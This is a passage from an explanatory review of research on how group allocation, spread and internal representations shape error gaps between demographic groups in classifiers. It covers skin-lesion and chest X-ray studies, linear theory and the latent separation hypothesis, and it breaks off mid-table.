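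Balancing a dataset can still help. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) reports that gender classifiers trained on a dataset of faces balanced across combinations of race and sex had more consistent true positive rates, especially for Black and Southeast Asian women. Their overall accuracy was slightly lower than that of classifiers trained on two less balanced datasets. The datasets contain different photographs, so balance may not account for the whole difference.

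### Skin lesions

The most relevant recent evidence on groups of people comes from skin-cancer detection. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 networks to tell malignant from benign lesions, using seven mixes of men and women, from all male to all female. They tested every network on a balanced set and measured the AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one.

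Each sex had its best results when the network trained on that sex alone, and results dropped modestly with mixed training. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that a single-sex network can specialise, while a mixed one must accommodate both sexes. But they held the total number of images fixed, so the drop could come entirely from having fewer images of the sex being tested. An all-male training set had 3,528 images of men's lesions, while the balanced set had 1,764. To isolate the effect of sharing a model, they would have to train on the same 1,764 images of men with and without the women's images.

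Scarcity also affected accuracy differently for the two sexes. The basic network did about equally well on both when only 5% of the images (roughly 176) came from men. When only 5% came from women, it did much better on men, and a smaller gap remained at 25%. So women's lesions may take more examples to learn, even though balanced training showed no gap. This is tentative, because Raumanns and colleagues repeated each test only five times and chose not to calculate statistical significance.

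Age gave a clearer case of unequal difficulty. The networks did best on younger patients whichever ages dominated the training set, even when people aged 50 or under supplied only 5% of the 2,348 training images, about 117. Difficulty outweighed scarcity here, much as it did for Hispanic patients in the intensive-care study by Chen and colleagues. Raumanns and colleagues didn't train on each age group separately, so we can't tell whether joint training amplified the difference.

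### A hard group that is also rare

Group size alone does not explain the error gaps, because equally sized groups in the CIFAR-100 pairs have different error. The pairs also raise the possibility that one group's error depends on which other group shares the model, even when the number of its own examples stays the same. A separate learning curve for each group cannot represent this dependence.

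This effect is different from the way scarcity and difficulty multiply in the scaling law. In the earlier worked example, neither group affected the other, so training them jointly or separately on the same examples would have given the same errors, and k would be exactly 1 at any allocation.

The distinction matters for measuring amplification in a rare group, because each group must have the same number of examples in joint and separate training. Suppose the slow-to-learn group supplies 1,000 of 10,000 examples, which gives a joint gap of 10.5 points. If the separate models train on 5,000 examples each, their gap is 2.8 points and k comes out at about 3.7, even though sharing a model has not widened the gap. If the separate models train on 9,000 and 1,000 examples, k is correctly 1.

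Bell and Sagun measured k only with groups of equal size, so their figures don't cover an under-represented group. Subramonian and colleagues came closest, comparing joint and separate training on a 90–10 split in which the minority had extra features. But their task was regression, which predicts a number, so the result may not carry over to classification errors. The class and skin-lesion studies from 2025 and 2026 don't calculate k, and nobody seems to have directly replicated Bell and Sagun's measurements.

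Joint training could either raise or lower the error of a rare, hard group. The group's examples would have only a tenth of the weight in the average loss, which should strengthen any tendency to fit the easy majority first. But a model trained only on the group's 1,000 examples would have high variance, and the majority's 9,000 might reduce it by supplying features that both groups can use. Joint training could then lower the rare group's error considerably, even if an equally hard group that matched the other group in size would have done better with its own model.

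## How do group size and group shape move a shared decision boundary?

A model that serves two groups usually has one decision boundary, the line or surface where its prediction changes from "no" to "yes". If the groups have different ideal boundaries, the model's boundary is a compromise that lies nearer the ideal boundary of the group with more influence on training. That influence depends on the group's size and shape, meaning how widely its members are spread out and where they lie relative to the other group. In the mathematical models that researchers have solved, size and difficulty mostly interact. Unequal sizes or different ideal boundaries alone often produce no error gap, but together they can produce a large one.

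### Two lines and one model

*Bias-inducing geometries* (Sarao Mannelli, Gerace and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a drug trial. Each patient is a point on a plane defined by two clinical measurements. One straight line separates the men who benefit from the drug from the men who don't, and a line at a slightly different angle does the same for women. Most patients lie on the same side of both lines. For patients between the lines, the right prediction for a man is wrong for a woman with the same measurements.

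Training looks for the model f with the lowest average loss over everyone:

L(f) = ρ R₁(f) + (1 − ρ) R₂(f)

Here R₁ and R₂ are the average losses in the two groups, and ρ is the first group's allocation. At the best compromise, any small shift in the boundary that lowers one group's weighted loss raises the other's by the same amount. A higher ρ moves this compromise towards the first group's ideal. In the earlier blood-marker example, the best cut-off jumped from one group's ideal to the other's because it minimised the number of errors. Most training methods minimise a smoother loss, so the boundary moves gradually as ρ changes.

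Jain, Nobahari and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Motion*, derived formulas that give the compromise exactly in a simple case. Both groups are round clouds of points with the same centre, both ideal lines pass through that centre, and a linear model minimises squared loss on unlimited data. The model's line then has the direction

w ∝ ρ s₁ w₁ + (1 − ρ) s₂ w₂

The arrows w₁ and w₂ have equal length and are perpendicular to the two ideal lines, and w is the matching arrow for the model's line. The spreads s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of each group's inputs. The papers use the square of the spread and call it the group's variance, which is different from variance in a model's predictions. A group's pull is therefore its allocation times its spread. Spread matters because a point far from the centre changes a linear model's weights more than a point close to it.

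Suppose the ideal lines for groups A and B are 30 degrees apart. Each group's error rate is the angle between its own line and the model's, divided by 180 degrees:

| B's allocation | B's spread | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as A's | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| 10% | Same as A's | 1.6% | 15.1% |
| 10% | Three times A's | 4.1% | 12.6% |
| 50% | Three times A's | 12.6% | 4.1% |

All of this error is model bias, since separate models would make no errors. If the two lines coincided, every error rate in the table would be zero. With equal spreads, a gap requires both unequal sizes and different lines, like those Claucich and colleagues created by tilting the women's boundary. But if B has three times A's spread, a balanced training set leaves A worse off. When B's allocation is 10%, tripling its spread has the same effect as raising its allocation to 25%.

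For any kind of model that minimises L exactly, raising a group's share can never increase that group's loss relative to the other's. To prove this, compare the best models for two values of ρ. Each must do at least as well as the other on the loss weighted by its own ρ, and adding those two inequalities gives the result. The result applies to average loss with unlimited data, so error rates and small samples can behave differently.

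The conflict between two groups is sharpest when a feature predicts opposite labels in them. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) considers a feature that always matches the label in one group and never does in the other. If the first group makes up a fraction ρ of the training set, the feature's overall correlation with the label is 2ρ − 1, which is zero when the groups are the same size and 0.8 when the first group supplies 90% of the examples.

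Wrong labels in one group can also affect the other groups. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) describes a network that classified breast density from mammograms. When the majority group had wrong labels, the network's internal features shifted for all groups, even though the network could tell the majority apart from the rest.

### The teacher-mixture model

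Real data have many more than two inputs, and training sets are finite. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues built a model with both properties that they could still solve. Two groups form overlapping round clouds in a space with d dimensions, and a fixed linear rule, called a teacher, labels each group. A single linear classifier then learns from n examples of both groups, using cross-entropy loss and a penalty on large weights. The researchers can set:

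- the allocation ρ;
- the spread of each group;
- the similarity q of the two rules, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles;
- the group-label correlation m, which measures how far a rule lines up with the direction from one group's centre to the other's;
- the amount of data α = n/d, the number of examples per input;
- a threshold for each rule, which changes how many of the group's labels are positive.

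They calculated the classifier's typical accuracy as n and d grow without bound with α fixed. They used the replica method from statistical physics, which isn't rigorous, but simulations matched its predictions. They report the ratio of the groups' accuracies and treat a ratio below 80% as serious. Accuracies of 72% and 90%, for instance, give a ratio of 80%.

The ratio fell below 80% when the rules differed and one group was rare. When the groups had equal allocation and equal spread, they had the same accuracy however much the rules differed. This is the same interaction as in the two-line example. More data cannot remove it because no single line fits both rules.

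The gap did not always disappear when both groups had the same rule, even though a linear classifier can represent that rule perfectly. The cause was the correlation between group and label. If m is above zero, one group has mostly positive labels and the other mostly negative. In one setting, with m = 0.2, the formulas imply 61% positive labels in one group and 39% in the other. With little data, the classifier overfits to the larger group. The gap shrinks as data accumulate, and it vanishes if m is zero.

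Sarao Mannelli and colleagues also found gaps when both groups had the same number of examples. When the groups had the same rule but one had more spread, the classifier was less accurate on that group. A group with only 10% of the examples could have the higher accuracy if its spread was small enough. They apply this to the drug trial, where a fair classifier may need more women than men in its training set if women's responses vary more.

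That conclusion depends on m, which is 0.5 in this experiment. A narrow group lies mostly on one side of the boundary, so most of its labels are the same and easy to guess. By the paper's formulas, a group with a spread of 0.71 has 76% of its labels on one side, and narrowing it to 0.32 raises this to 94%. If m and the thresholds are zero and both groups share the same rule, spread cancels out of the formula and the groups have the same error. So the experiment shows only that more varied groups are harder when a narrower spread would make their labels more uniform.

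In ridge regression too, Subramonian and colleagues found gaps between groups that share a rule.

To check their model on real data, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues split a sample of CelebA photographs into two groups by whether the person was wearing lipstick. They trained a linear classifier to predict wavy hair, with the same ratio of positive to negative labels in both groups. As one group's share of the training data rose, its error fell and the other's rose, until the two curves crossed. Data from a US survey of medical spending, split by age, gave a similar crossing. The test is fairly weak because the researchers chose wavy hair for its symmetric curves, and other attributes gave many different shapes. They report that their model can reproduce all these shapes with suitable settings, but a model that flexible is hard to refute.

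### When one group's data helps the other

A developer could avoid the compromise by training a separate model for each group. In the teacher-mixture model, this usually makes the smaller group worse off. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues gave one group 10% of the examples and compared joint with separate training:

- With very little data, the shared classifier overfits, and the smaller group loses more accuracy from this than the larger one.
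- With a moderate amount of data and similar rules, both groups do better with a shared classifier.
- With plenty of data, the larger group no longer gains, because its own examples are enough.

As with the Goodreads reviews, a small group gains more from the lower variance than it loses from being pulled towards the other group's rule.

There are also options between one model and two. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues trained two linear classifiers, one for each group, and added a penalty for differences between their weights:

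(γ/2) ‖W₁ − W₂‖²

The classifiers are independent when γ is zero and effectively the same when it is very large. In the artificial data, an intermediate γ narrowed the accuracy gap without lowering accuracy for the larger group, and roughly the same value was best on several fairness measures. Giving one group's examples more weight in a single classifier did not achieve this, because the best weight was different for each measure. The coupled method requires each person's group, although it still worked until about a quarter of the group assignments were wrong. A preliminary test on CelebA looked promising.

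### Which group the model favours during training

These results describe a model at the end of training. Jain and colleagues studied how the model gets there. They used the teacher-mixture data, but trained a linear model with squared loss on a stream of examples, using each example once. They proved that as the number of inputs grows, the path of training follows a set of differential equations, which they solved. The favoured group can change twice:

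| Stage | Group that the model favours |
|---|---|
| Early, if the groups have different centres | The larger, narrower group, whose labels are more lopsided |
| Middle | The group with more spread |
| Late | The group with the larger product of allocation and spread |

In the early stage, the model learns the direction between the two centres. Where labels are lopsided, this direction predicts many of them without the true rule. The distance between the centres gives a strong signal, so the model learns the direction in time 1/(η(v + Δ)), compared with 1/(ηΔ) for the true rules. Here η is a measure of the learning rate, v grows with the square of the distance between the centres, and Δ is the average squared spread. In one of the paper's examples, v is 100 and Δ is 0.2, so the model learns this direction about 500 times faster than the true rules.

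A shortcut of this kind can make the minority worse off than before training started. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which a misleading feature matches the label in the majority group and contradicts it in the minority. The minority's loss rises at first if

(strength of misleading feature) × (2 × majority's share − 1) > strength of true feature

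With a 90% majority, the condition holds only if the misleading feature is more than 1.25 times as strong as the true one. With a 60% majority, it has to be more than five times as strong, and with equal groups the condition can never hold. The condition depends on the imbalance multiplied by the strength of the misleading feature.

The middle and late stages are easiest to see when the two groups have the same centre, because there is then no early shortcut. In another of Jain and colleagues' examples, the rules are similar, and the smaller group has 20% of the examples but 3.2 times the spread. The smaller group's loss falls about three times as fast at first, since the initial speeds depend mainly on the ratio of the spreads. In the late stage, the larger group's pull is 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.25 and the smaller group's is 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, so the larger group ends up with the lower loss. With these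 spreads and a small learning rate, the larger group overtakes the smaller one only if it has more than about 76% of the examples.

The switch occurs because the model's weights start small and grow. The wider group has larger inputs, so small weights are enough to bring its outputs near the targets of +1 and −1. The narrower group needs larger weights, and as the weights grow to fit it, the wider group's outputs overshoot the targets and its loss rises again. A penalty on large weights can prevent this and leave the wider group ahead.

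A switch in loss therefore need not bring a switch in error rates. When the groups share a centre, the error rate depends only on the direction of the model's line. According to the paper's equations, a model that starts from zero keeps the same relative alignment with the two rules throughout training, so the group with the lower error rate never changes. But the error rates did switch when Jain and colleagues trained neural networks on groups with different centres, so the effect isn't limited to squared loss.

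More spread helps a group in the middle and late stages in Jain and colleagues' setting, whereas it hurt in Sarao Mannelli and colleagues' experiment. Jain and colleagues assume unlimited examples and two conflicting rules, so the outcome depends mainly on which group's rule the classifier follows, and larger inputs have more influence on it. In the other experiment, data are scarce and the groups share a rule, so the narrower group benefits from its more uniform labels. A developer therefore can't tell from spread alone which group will do worse.

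### Checks on digits, objects and faces

Jain and colleagues looked for these switches in three image datasets. The most controlled test used MNIST's handwritten digits, with digits 0 to 4 as one group and 5 to 9 as the other. A two-layer network had to detect whether a digit was rotated, and the angle of rotation differed between the groups. They changed a group's spread by multiplying its images' pixel values by a constant.

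In one version, the first group had 10% of the images and five times the spread of the second. The late-stage rule gives the first group a pull of 0.1 × 1 = 0.10 and the second 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. As predicted, the network favoured the first group early in training and the second late in training. When the researchers also made rotated digits more common in one group than in the other, the favoured group changed twice. They averaged these results over 100 runs.

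The CIFAR10 experiment put four categories in each group and used average brightness as a stand-in for spread. The darker group needed a larger share of the images to reach the same loss as the brighter group, and this share grew with the difference in brightness. Changing the share made almost no difference for most of training, which fits the prediction that group size matters late. With 80% of the images, the darker group did worse than the brighter group at first but better by the end.

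The CelebA experiment used a ResNet-18 network already trained on other photographs and trained only a new final layer. The group with higher test accuracy switched for three pairs of attributes, such as predicting eyeglasses with groups defined by bags under the eyes. But several other pairs showed no switch, and each result is an average of only four runs. The results therefore show that a switch can happen under ordinary conditions, but not how common it is.

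These experiments suggest that if a developer stops training early to save money, the error gap may depend on when training stops, and may even have the opposite sign from the gap after full training.

### Equal measurement noise, unequal error

The way two groups are measured can also give them different ideal boundaries, even if the same rule holds for both. *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies this in linear regression. Suppose a student's knowledge completely determines a later exam score, but a college sees only a noisy test of that knowledge. Even if the noise is equally large for every student and the college has unlimited data, its predictions have a larger error for one group than for the other.

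Very high or low test scores are partly due to luck, so the best-fitting line is flatter than the true one and pulls every prediction towards the overall average. This adds more error for a group whose average is far from the overall one. A small group's average tends to be further away, because the large group mostly determines the overall average.

In Khani and Liang's example, knowledge has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5 in the larger group, which makes up two thirds of the students. In the smaller group, the mean is 4 and the variance is 1. The measurement noise has a variance of 1. The fitted slope is 0.73 instead of 1, so the model overestimates the larger group by 0.27 on average and underestimates the smaller one by 0.55. The mean squared errors are 0.64 and 0.90. With one input and a true slope of 1, the formula for the gap (smaller group minus larger) is

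Gap = Λ² [(V_small − V_large) + (P_large − P_small) × D²]

- Λ is the share of the variation in test scores that comes from noise, here 3/11.
- V is the variance of knowledge within each group.
- P is each group's share of the students.
- D is the difference between the groups' means.

The difference in variance contributes 0.04 to the gap, and the difference in size 0.22. These contributions add, but size acts only by multiplying the squared difference in means, so it has no effect if the means are equal. If the larger group also has the larger variance, the contributions have opposite signs and can cancel.

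Giving the model each student's group improves predictions for both groups. In the example, the errors fall to 0.34 and 0.52, and the gap no longer depends on the groups' sizes or means. However, two students with the same test score but from different groups would get predictions 1.8 points apart. The remaining gap is mostly irreducible, since even a separate regression for each group would have errors of 0.33 and 0.50. The same amount of noise causes larger errors when there is more variation to predict.

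Khani and Liang then added artificial noise to real datasets, which don't meet all the theory's assumptions. For crime rates in US communities, with two groups of equal size defined by race, more noise widened the gap. By the formula, this must come from the difference in variance. For law students' grades, where 86% of the students were white, noise raised the minority's error more, but only when the model had no information about race. This fits the prediction about group size. When they split the law students by sex instead, the groups had similar means and variances, and noise did not widen the gap.

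### How little a small group moves the model

If one group is much larger, the trained model may hardly differ from one that has never seen the smaller group. Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, put a limit on the difference. For linear regression, let θ be the weights fitted to everyone, θ₁ the weights fitted to the majority alone and θ₀ the weights fitted to the minority alone. Then

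‖θ − θ₁‖ ≤ 2 × [λ_max(n₀S₀) / λ_min(n₁S₁)] × (1 + ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the minority and the majority, and S₀ and S₁ describe how much each group's inputs vary. The largest variation in any direction is λ_max, and the smallest is λ_min. Both S₀ and S₁ must be invertible, which means each group's inputs vary at least a little in every direction.

Size and variability multiply in this ratio, so halving the number of minority examples has the same effect on it as halving their variability. Variability here is the square of the spread, while the late-stage rule in *Bias in Motion* uses the spread itself. They differ because a regression target grows with the input, so a group's spread counts twice, through the inputs and through the targets. A yes-or-no label stays the same size, so the spread counts only once.

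With a single input, a 5% minority and equal variability, the ratio is 5/95, or about 0.05. If the ideal weights for the two groups differ by 1, the bound is 0.21, while the actual distance is 0.05. The bound is loose even in this easy case, and it becomes uninformative if the majority's inputs barely vary in some direction. It also limits the distance between weights rather than the error gap. If the two groups have nearly the same ideal weights, a model fitted only to the majority can still predict well for the minority.

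Bachoc and colleagues prove a similar result for other models, including some neural networks, but they must assume that the majority's loss curves sharply wherever it is nearly flat. They therefore also measured the effect directly by training a ResNet-18 on the majority in a two-class image task, then continuing to train it on everyone, with a minority of about 3%. The weights changed by only 0.6%, but this took 469 passes through the data on average. In theory too, training lowers the majority's loss except close to points where that loss is already flat.

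The delay can be long even when training starts from scratch. With one CIFAR-10 category cut to 50 images and 5,000 left in each of the others, a ResNet-18 got almost none of the 50 right for about 60 passes through the training data. In the Adult data, high-earning women made up 3% of the training records. After overall training accuracy reached 90%, accuracy for these women took about four times as long again to reach that level. Larger networks generally had shorter delays. These experiments define the minority partly or wholly by its label and measure mainly accuracy on the training data, so they are stronger evidence about rare classes than about error gaps between subgroups.

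The delay also depends on how the training method uses the loss to update the weights. Plain gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope of the loss, so a small group, which contributes little to the slope, has little effect. Other methods rescale the steps. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) analysed simplified versions of several methods and found that rescaling makes the delay less sensitive to the minority's size. In its experiments on text, tables and images, AdamW and Muon, two widely used methods that rescale, did better on minority data than stochastic gradient descent. The theory covers only the moment when some possible minority starts to gain at the majority's expense, and that minority may not be the group a developer is worried about.

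## When does more data from a group lower its error?

More data from a group lowers its error when the model can learn something from those examples that it can't learn from the rest of the training data. If it can learn the same thing from another group's examples, it makes little difference which group the data come from. This distinction matters for chest X-rays, where two studies of the same image collections seemed to disagree about whether training on more images of women lowers the error for women.

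### Men and women in chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained networks to recognise 14 chest diseases. They varied women's share of the training images from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, keeping the total number of images fixed. The men's and women's images contained equal numbers of cases of each disease, so differences in disease frequency could not explain the results. The researchers repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of an image collection from the US National Institutes of Health, and checked the results with two other network designs and a second dataset, CheXpert.

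Both sexes had a lower AUC when the network had trained only on the other sex. When a sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUC across diseases was still significantly lower than with a balanced set. But raising a sex's share from 50% to 100% made no significant difference, as you would expect if the learning curve were flattening.

Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, used the same two collections but only one image per patient, because some patients had as many as 184. Where possible, they picked an image with a disease label, since "no finding" labels are often wrong. They trained a separate network for each disease on data with 0%, 50% or 100% women, using ten random splits. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), men had better results at every mix in the NIH images, even when every training image showed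 a woman, but the pattern reversed in CheXpert.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Larrazabal and colleagues compared each sex's results under different mixes, while the pneumothorax finding compares women with men under the same mix. A larger share of women can improve women's results and still leave them worse than men's. Weng and colleagues also found that the mix strongly affected results for some diseases, but it had little effect for others. Alloula and colleagues cite Weng's study for cases where women's results stayed flat or fell as their share rose. An average over 14 diseases, like the one Larrazabal and colleagues report, can hide such cases.

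Breast tissue, which can leave the lungs underexposed, was one suspected cause of the persistent gap. When Weng and colleagues cropped out the bottom two fifths of each image, performance fell slightly for both sexes but the gap remained. They also trained networks on one collection and tested them on the other. The large pneumothorax gap appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection the network had trained on, so its cause probably lay in those images.

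### Chest drains

A year later, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, found a likely cause. Doctors usually treat a pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on the X-ray. Networks learn to look for the tube, which is a spurious correlation: it shows that someone has already treated the patient. The proportion of patients with a drain differed by sex:

| Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
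|---|---|---|
| NIH, with pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
| CheXpert, with pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert, without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

In the NIH images, a classifier using the shortcut detects a larger share of sick men than of sick women. In CheXpert, it raises more false alarms among healthy men than among healthy women. This would explain why the classifier did better on men in NIH and worse on them in CheXpert.

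Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation on CheXpert. AUC differed significantly between the sexes in an ordinary test set (p < 0.001), but not in one where equal proportions of men and women had drains (p > 0.1). A non-significant difference can still be real, and non-experts supplied some of the drain labels. But if the explanation is right, adding images of untreated patients should narrow the gap more than adding images of women, which would help little because the network would learn the same shortcut from them.

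Observational comparisons can't show whether more data from a group would lower its error. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.853 for men and 0.798 for women in CheXpert, and links the gap to the larger number of men in the data. But unless a study varies the proportion of men and women, it can't separate the effect of having fewer women in the data from that of other factors, such as chest drains.

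The largest recent test suggests that many group differences in classifier performance on chest X-rays do not come from what the model has learned about each group. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) built 117 models by training a simple classifier on the fixed output of each of nine image networks for each of 13 findings. AUCs differed significantly between men and women in only one of five collections. They did not differ significantly between racial groups for any model in either of the two hospitals that recorded race.

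The false positive rates did differ by race. With one decision threshold for all groups, the gap was significant for 107 models in one hospital and 54 in the other. The median gaps were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding. This happens when a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. Pretraining the image networks on racially balanced data did not remove the pattern. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining each group's threshold before retraining a model, since changing a threshold requires no new images.

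The sex mix had little effect in a COVID-19 study, *Does imbalance in chest X-ray datasets produce biased deep learning approaches* (Álvarez-Rodríguez, de Moura and colleagues, 2022), which tried 11 mixes of men and women in steps of ten percentage points. The mix slightly affected two of three screening tasks, while training on a single age range had a small effect on all three. But all the COVID-19 images came from one hospital group and all the others from a different collection, so a network could score well by recognising where an image came from, which would work equally well for both sexes.

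### When the other group's data help more

Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease from the brain scans of 379 people, using five sex ratios that ranged from all men to all women. The ratio made no significant difference to a logistic regression that used only age and three brain volumes. Surprisingly, a neural network that used the whole scan tended to do better on both sexes when the training set included more women.

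This trend was statistically significant only in a harder test, predicting which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop Alzheimer's within five years. In that test, men's results improved as women replaced men in the training data. The scaling law from *Representation Matters* can't reproduce this improvement. Replacing a man with a woman reduces the number of men and leaves the total unchanged, so men's error in the formula can only rise or stay the same.

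Petersen and colleagues hypothesize that the disease may look different in women who have a diagnosis, which could make their scans more useful as training examples. If so, the value of an example depends on how clearly it shows the disease as well as on which group it comes from.

Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, repeated the design with smartphone photographs of 1,179 skin lesions from Brazil. Changing the mix of men and women had no significant effect on either a logistic regression or a neural network, though the network was more accurate for men (68.7%) than for women (65.0%). But each test set had only 104 patients, too few to rule out a modest effect of the mix. Raumanns and colleagues, using a much larger collection of skin images, found that women's results worsened when women were scarce.

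### Three explanations that don't hold up

Alloula and colleagues set out to explain why the training mix matters for some groups and not for others. They used the two-round training described earlier, with 11 allocations of a fixed total, on four tasks:

- telling even from odd digits in MNIST, with the digits coloured red or green;
- detecting fluid around the lungs in MIMIC-CXR;
- telling malignant from benign skin lesions in HAM10000;
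- recognising toxic comments in Civil Comments, where the groups depend on what a comment mentions, such as religion or race.

The table gives the change in a group's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) as its allocation rises from 0% to 100%. The figures are fitted slopes, averaged over the two groups that each attribute defines:

| Dataset | Attribute | Change in balanced accuracy |
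|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | X-ray view | +3.4 points |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | +2.6 |
| | Age | +0.9 |
| | Sex | +0.4 |
| | Race | −0.3 |
| HAM10000 | Source of the image | +12.9 |
| | Location on the body | +8.2 |
| | Sex | +5.8 |
| Civil Comments | Mentions sexual orientation | +9.4 |
| | Mentions race | +3.7 |
| | Mentions gender | +2.3 |

Because the total amount of training data is fixed, a change of zero means that a group's own examples help it no more than the other group's do. Extra data may still help the group. The table also shows that the effect of an attribute can differ between tasks. The share of each sex hardly mattered for chest X-rays but mattered a good deal for skin lesions, where the training sets were also much smaller.

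Alloula and colleagues tested three common explanations. Perhaps the groups that gain most from a larger share are those that were rare in the initial training data, those on which the initial model did badly, or those with very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases. They calculated how strongly each property correlated with the change in a group's loss:

| Property of the group | MIMIC-CXR | HAM10000 | Civil Comments |
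|---|---|---|---|
| Initial prevalence | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Initial accuracy | **0.52** | 0.06 | **0.93** |
| Class imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | **−0.95** |

Only the figures in bold are statistically significant. No property reliably predicted gains across all three datasets, and rarity was not significant in any. Initial accuracy was significant in two, so it may help predict which groups will gain, but a developer with a new dataset would not know whether it would help there.

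### Latent separation

Their own explanation, the *latent separation hypothesis*, is that the more a neural network's internal representations differ between two groups, the more the groups' results depend on the training mix. An internal representation is the list of numbers the network computes from an input, and the network's last layer makes the prediction from that list. If diseased men and diseased women have similar representations, and so do healthy men and healthy women, the last layer can learn from men's data how to classify women. If the representations differ, it may need training data from both.

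Comparing people with the same label matters because, if a larger share of men than women in a dataset are ill, the two groups' representations will differ on average even if the disease looks identical in both.

Alloula and colleagues measure separation mainly by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For a histogram, it is half the sum of the absolute differences between the bars. Suppose a representation is a single number that can be low, medium or high. Among diseased patients, the proportions are 20%, 30% and 50% for men and 25%, 30% and 45% for women. The distance is

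½ × (0.05 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05

The hypothesis has a theorem behind it, which covers the case where the representation is fixed and only the last layer changes. Take two last layers, trained on different mixes. If the distance between the groups is at most ε for each label, then for either group

|difference in the group's accuracy| ≤ 2ε + |difference in overall accuracy|

where "accuracy" means balanced accuracy. Suppose healthy men and women are also 0.05 apart. One last layer trains on 10% women and has an overall accuracy of 80%; the other trains on 50% women and has 81%. Women's accuracy under the two can differ by at most 2 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.11, or 11 points.

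A last layer divides representations into a "yes" region and a "no" region. Its accuracy on diseased women is the probability that a diseased woman's representation falls in the "yes" region. This is within ε of the same probability for all diseased patients, because the groups are at most ε apart. The same is true for healthy patients and for the other last layer. Each last layer therefore adds at most ε to the difference, and the rest is the difference in overall accuracy.

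By the same reasoning, the gap between men's and women's balanced accuracies is at most ε with any one last layer, or five points in the example. If two groups have nearly the same representations for each label, neither group can be much harder than the other to classify from those representations.

### Testing the hypothesis

The coloured digits give the clearest test. Alloula and colleagues divided the images by colour and also by whether the digit was below 5. To tell odd from even, a network must distinguish the digits but can ignore their colour. As expected, the distance between low and high digits (0.17) was about twice the distance between red and green digits, which was close to the distance between random groups.

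When low or high digits became scarce in the second round of training, accuracy on them fell sharply. Accuracy on red and green digits hardly changed, even when one colour was missing from that round. The groups had equal prevalence, equal initial accuracy and equal shares of odd and even digits, so none of these three common explanations accounts for the contrast.

In the other three datasets, allocation generally mattered more for attributes with greater separation. The correlation also appeared when the researchers retrained the whole network or trained it from scratch, although the theorem doesn't cover those cases. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.93, depending on the dataset, the method and the measure of distance. At the low end of that range, separation is a poor predictor of how much allocation matters, and each correlation is based on only about five to 11 attributes.

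To test whether the correlation between separation and dependence on allocation is causal, Alloula and colleagues tried reducing separation. While training a network on MIMIC-CXR, they added a penalty that pulled together the average representations of front-view and side-view X-rays with the same label. Measured separation fell by about 13%, and the effect of allocation on a group's accuracy fell from about one percentage point to zero. But overall accuracy dropped from 79.4% to 73.7%, so as a remedy the penalty loses far more accuracy than it saves. The experiment supports a causal link, though a network that has become worse in general might also be less sensitive to allocation.

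### Adapting large X-ray models

Alloula and colleagues also applied the idea to CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. Both are foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. In both, the groups furthest apart were those defined by how the X-ray was taken, followed by those defined by age, ethnicity and sex.

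The researchers then trained a new last layer to detect fluid around the lungs. Balancing the data by view or scanner type raised average accuracy across the groups by two to three points, but balancing by sex or race had little effect. Adjusting some of CheXagent's internal weights gave a similar result, and the correlations between separation and the effect of allocation ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

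The features of such models do differ by sex and race. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) found differences in ten of 12 comparisons of one model's features across these groups. But with 127,118 X-rays, even a small difference is statistically significant. The size of the separation is what matters for the training mix, and it was smaller for sex and race than for the type of image.

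The measured distances can be too large or too small. Small samples inflate them. In HAM10000, which had only 1,000 test images, even random groups were more than 0.25 apart, so the theorem's bound on the change in accuracy was more than 50 points. The distances can also be too small because the theorem requires the distance between whole representations, but the researchers measured each of the representation's numbers separately and averaged the results. Two groups can match on every number and still differ in how the numbers combine, so the average can fail to guarantee the bound.

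Most of the effects are also modest, and the groups are coarse. Even if the balance of white and non-white patients doesn't matter, the share of a particular ethnic group within "non-white" might. Alloula and colleagues recommend using separation to decide which attributes to focus on, but advise against calculating precise proportions from it.

### Hard groups that gain, and hard groups that don't

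The theorem works in one direction only. Small separation means that allocation can't matter much, but large separation doesn't mean that it must. An invented example shows why. A model gives each patient a score, and scores for each label follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

| Group | Average score, diseased | Average score, healthy | Best cut-off | Error at that cut-off |
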